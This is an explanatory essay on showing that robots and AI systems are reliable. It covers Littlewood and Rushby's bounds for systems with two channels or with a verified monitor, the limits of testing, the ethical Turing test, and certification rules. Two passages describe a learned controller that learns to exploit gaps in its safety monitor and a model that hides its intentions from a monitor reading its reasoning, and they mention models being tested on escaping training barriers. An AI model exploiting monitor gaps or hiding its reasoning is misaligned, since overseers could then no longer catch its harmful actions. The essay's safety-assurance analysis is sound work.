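In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a discovery about one channel may change people's opinion of the other. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needed, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared faults into a separate probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if one exists. The bound becomes approximately:

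C + P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' own probabilities. With C at one in 100,000, the total in the example is about two in 100,000. That value for C comes from British nuclear practice, where assessors accept no smaller figure for shared faults, however good the evidence looks.

Another method, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that fails so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes.

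### A learned controller with a verified monitor

A reactor can be shut down, but a home robot has to keep working. Littlewood and Rushby therefore also analyse systems in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm when the working channel breaks a safety rule. The rate of undetected failures is then at most:

M + F_A × P_B

F_A is how often the working channel breaks the rule, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as sensors.

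Suppose a learned controller attempts a harmful movement once in 1,000 hours, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its verified monitor is imperfect, and a shared camera causes a failure once in 100,000 hours. The bound is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011 per hour, or about one failure in 91,000 hours, which is much better than one in 1,000 hours. But the camera accounts for about 91% of the remaining risk, so a perfect proof of the monitor would only improve the figure to one failure in 100,000 hours.

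The multiplication also does not show how the failures would be distributed. Most likely the monitor blocks every harmful movement, but there is a small chance that it has a flaw and, on the worst assumption, blocks none. The result therefore does not mean that the monitor lets through one harmful movement in every 1,000. If a company sells 10,000 robots with the same monitor, they all have the flaw or none does. An average that looks acceptable for one robot may conceal a small chance of a disaster across the whole fleet.

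Learning can also break the third step of the argument. Suppose engineers train the controller with the monitor already in place and reward it for finishing tasks quickly. If the monitor has a gap, the controller may learn to use it and attempt harmful movements more often. Suppose it attempts one on 1 in 1,000 tasks if there is no gap and on 1 in 10 if there is. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gap, the probability of harm on a task is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the controller's average failure rate by the chance of a gap would wrongly give about 1 in 900,000. Engineers can avoid this problem by training the controller without the monitor, as long as it stops learning once they add the monitor.

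A monitor also adds the risk of false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby point out that only the monitor can cause these, because the working channel can't raise an alarm. They conclude that either the evidence for the monitor must be very strong or a false alarm must do little harm. A home robot meets the second condition if it responds to an alarm by asking a carer what to do, but not if it freezes while lifting a resident out of bed.

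### Why a wrong specification defeats the monitor

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received data correctly showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. Its designers had considered such a rate implausible and treated it as a sign of a fault in the aircraft's data connections, so the system reset itself. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the reset.

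Littlewood and Rushby give another example. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could no longer send commands. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both control computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer had affected both the fuel control and the warning.

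They recommend that monitors check conditions taken directly from the safety case, such as whether fuel is properly distributed among the tanks, instead of the detailed requirements of one component. For a home robot, a monitor would similarly check that a resident who has fallen gets help within ten minutes. Checking only that the robot has dialled the emergency number would not detect that nobody answered the call.

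An ethical rule, however, may itself be wrong. If the rule forbids entry without consent and makes no exception for an unconscious resident, a verified monitor will reliably stop a learned controller that was about to help her. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, a mistaken rule belongs in C because it affects both channels. If there is a 0.10 doubt about the rules, as in the bedroom robot example, the bound can't be lower than 0.10, however good the monitor is. Nuclear engineers can defend a value of one in 100,000 for C partly because people agree on what it means for a reactor to fail to shut down, but such a figure seems hard to defend for a set of ethical rules.

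### How far testing can go

Testing the whole robot covers everything at once, including the rules, sensors, logic and motors. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Littlewood and Rushby think one in 10,000 is about the limit of what such testing can establish in practice. Aviation authorities want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Three billion hours of testing is more than 340,000 years, so engineers need other evidence that a system is that reliable.

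The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real use, with each situation appearing as often as it would in practice, and the testers can tell whether the system has failed. It is easy to tell whether a reactor failed to shut down, but for ethical behaviour someone has to judge each trial. If the judges notice only 80% of violations, 300 trials with no violations noticed show that the violation rate is below about 1.25%, rather than 1%. If the judges tend to miss the same problems as the designers, the trials may show very little.

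Proof has an advantage over random testing when failures are rare. The consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified had 65,536 possible combinations of predicted results. If it had made a mistake on only one of them, testing 300 at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. A model checker can't miss the mistake because it examines every combination.

Proof and testing can also strengthen each other. Suppose that after a proof, assessors still think there is a 10% chance that a component has a flaw, and that a flawed version would fail in 1% of trials. A flawed component would pass 300 trials only about 5% of the time. If the component passes them all, the probability that it has no flaw rises to:

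0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994

Without the proof, the assessors might have started at 50% confidence, and the 300 clean trials would have raised it to about 95%. But if a flawed version would fail only once in 100,000 trials, those 300 trials leave the 90% confidence they started with after the proof almost unchanged.

If a trial reveals a failure in a component that was supposed to be perfect, that claim is false. Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole component must then be replaced. Correcting the one error and keeping the old estimate would ignore what the failure revealed about how people built and checked the component.

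### Using one kind of evidence to correct another

Proofs, simulations, experiments and user consultation rest on different assumptions, so each can expose mistakes in the others. An invented example shows how this might work for the bedroom robot.

A team proves that the robot leaves the bedroom within 30 seconds after the resident withdraws her consent, assuming the doorway is clear. A simulation with visitors in the house shows that people often stand in the doorway, and that the robot then takes two minutes. In trials with real residents, people who want the robot to go rarely say so. They turn away or stop talking, and the robot doesn't record this as withdrawing consent. In interviews, several residents say they mind the camera more than the robot, and would prefer the robot to switch the camera off at once and wait.

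The proof was valid throughout, but the team now needs a different specification, perhaps that the camera turns off within one second, and a better way to recognise when someone has withdrawn her consent. They then have to write a new proof, and the cycle may begin again. Webster and colleagues went through part of this cycle when they rebuilt their Care-O-bot model from the records of a person living with the robot.

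Model checking can also reveal problems that trials miss. In the grid version of Winfield and colleagues' robot, the model checker automatically found a starting position that leaves the robot without a good option, which trials might never have shown. If a simulation produces a run that a proof has ruled out, either the two models differ or one of the tools is faulty, and the team can follow the run step by step to find out which.

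Assessors can keep gathering evidence after people start using a system. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that would store the robot's inner states in the moments before an accident. Investigators could then see whether the robot had applied a bad rule, received false information or failed to carry out a good decision. Over time, assessors could use these records to replace some of their guesses about each doubt with measurements.

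### The ethical Turing test

The ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choices with an ethicist's, is one way to test ethical behaviour directly. Allen and colleagues proposed it in 2000, and Anderson and Anderson later developed and implemented it. The test is attractive for learned systems because it requires no written rules or access to the machine's inner workings.

The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Charisi and colleagues note that the ethical version is open to all the same objections. The best known is that a machine may imitate the right answers without having whatever produces them in a person. The imitation may fail in a new kind of situation.

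The score can also mislead. A machine that has to agree with the ethicist in 95% of 200 dilemmas can disagree in ten and still pass. If ten of the dilemmas involve a threat to somebody's life, it could pass despite getting all of those wrong. A fairer test would set a separate pass mark for the most serious cases. It would also measure how often ethicists agree with each other, because a machine that matches one ethicist 80% of the time has done well if a second ethicist matches the first only 75% of the time.

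Comparing choices also ignores the reasons for them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, and the other believes that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. A certifier should treat the two cases differently even though the behaviour is the same. A proof about a program with explicit beliefs can distinguish them, but it can't show whether people find the resulting choices acceptable. It is useful to combine the proof with an ethical Turing test, which can show this.

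### What certifiers accept

Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. It is a legal assessment, not a scientific one, and it usually relies on standards, which are documents where experts explain how to show compliance. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a tool to check. Most standards also barely covered machines that make their own decisions.

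"Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems" proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each differently. The lowest layer contains reactions, such as keeping balance. The middle layer contains definite rules, such as traffic laws, and the top layer contains more abstract principles, which may conflict and need priorities. Model checking suits the rules layer best, while the reactions of a physical machine need more testing. The principles layer includes ethical choices, and a certifier first has to know which principles society wants. Standards give only limited help with this. The British standard BS 8611, for instance, lists ethical issues that robot designers should consider but does not prescribe the answers.

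Aviation has the most experience of accepting proofs. DO-178C is the main guidance for certifying aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 explains how a manufacturer can use formal methods to meet some of the objectives that would otherwise require testing. The manufacturer has to justify the method and its assumptions, and still has to test the software on the real hardware. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines also allow a system needing the highest level of assurance to combine a working channel built to a level two steps lower with a simple monitor built to the highest.

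These rules were designed for software that people write. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but it does not demand a mathematical proof of any of them. It leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and regulators presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows an officially recognised standard that covers them.

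The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. According to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and addresses ethics as well as technical assurance and human factors. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses the same two categories, with assisting people as Level 1 and working with them as Level 2. An aircraft that makes ethical choices without a person, like the one Dennis and colleagues simulated, would be beyond both levels.

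AI companies have begun to use the language of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

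OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may still prevent harm. Littlewood and Rushby's formula would apply only if one of the layers were simple enough to be perfect. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is not that simple, because it depends on what the model writes down, and a model that hides its intentions may defeat several layers at once. The best candidate is the barrier that cuts the training computers off from the internet, since people can state "no message can leave" exactly. OpenAI tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to get out. This is a demanding test, but the attempts are not a random sample of normal use, so the 3/n rule can't be used to estimate from these failed attempts how often the barriers would fail in normal use.

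### What "formally verified" should disclose

Charisi and colleagues ask for a clear indication of how far a system has been checked, and calling it "formally verified" doesn't provide one. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a proof may concern an abstract design, a detailed model or the code that runs, and may or may not include the sensors and the people nearby. The property proved may be as weak as "the program never crashes" or as strong as "the program does everything in its specification".

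The disclosure for Bremner and colleagues' ethical component could look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What has been proved? | The component never selects a task that its rules rank below another, and it always selects one |
| Of what? | A translated version of the component, and not the Python code that ran on the robot |
| In which cases? | Up to three candidate tasks, although the robot sometimes compared five |
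| Under which assumptions? | Preferences between tasks are transitive, and no two tasks are each preferable to the other |
| Which tools must people trust? | The model checker AJPF and the program that made the translation |
| Who chose the rules, and why? | The team chose Asimov's laws as a test and does not recommend them |
| What does the proof leave out? | Whether the predictions are accurate, and whether the robot carries out the task |
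| What other evidence is there? | Experiments with two small robots in an arena |

A commercial product also needs a version number and a statement of which changes would invalidate the proof. If a company retrains the neural network in a fall detector, a robustness proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one. A proof about a separate monitor still holds when a company replaces the language model being monitored, as long as the new model's actions still pass through the monitor and the monitor's symbols still describe those actions correctly.

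Most care home residents would not read such a table, but the manufacturer could tell them the main points: "We have proved that the robot follows its rules about when to enter your room. We have not proved that it will always notice if you fall, and in tests it missed about one fall in 100. Here are the rules, and here is how to ask for a change."
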